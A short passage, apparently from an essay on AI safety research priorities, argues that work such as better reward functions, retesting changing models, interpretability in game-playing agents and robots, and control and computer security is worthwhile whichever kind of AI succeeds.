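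Some safety work is useful on several paths. Better reward functions would help with both today's reinforcement learning and Silver's agents. Researchers can use existing open models to practise retesting a model as it changes, and they can look for unfamiliar concepts in game-playing agents and robots. Control and computer security matter whatever kind of AI a company builds. Someone who is unsure which path will succeed has good reason to start with this work and leave methods that depend on one unbuilt design to a smaller group.
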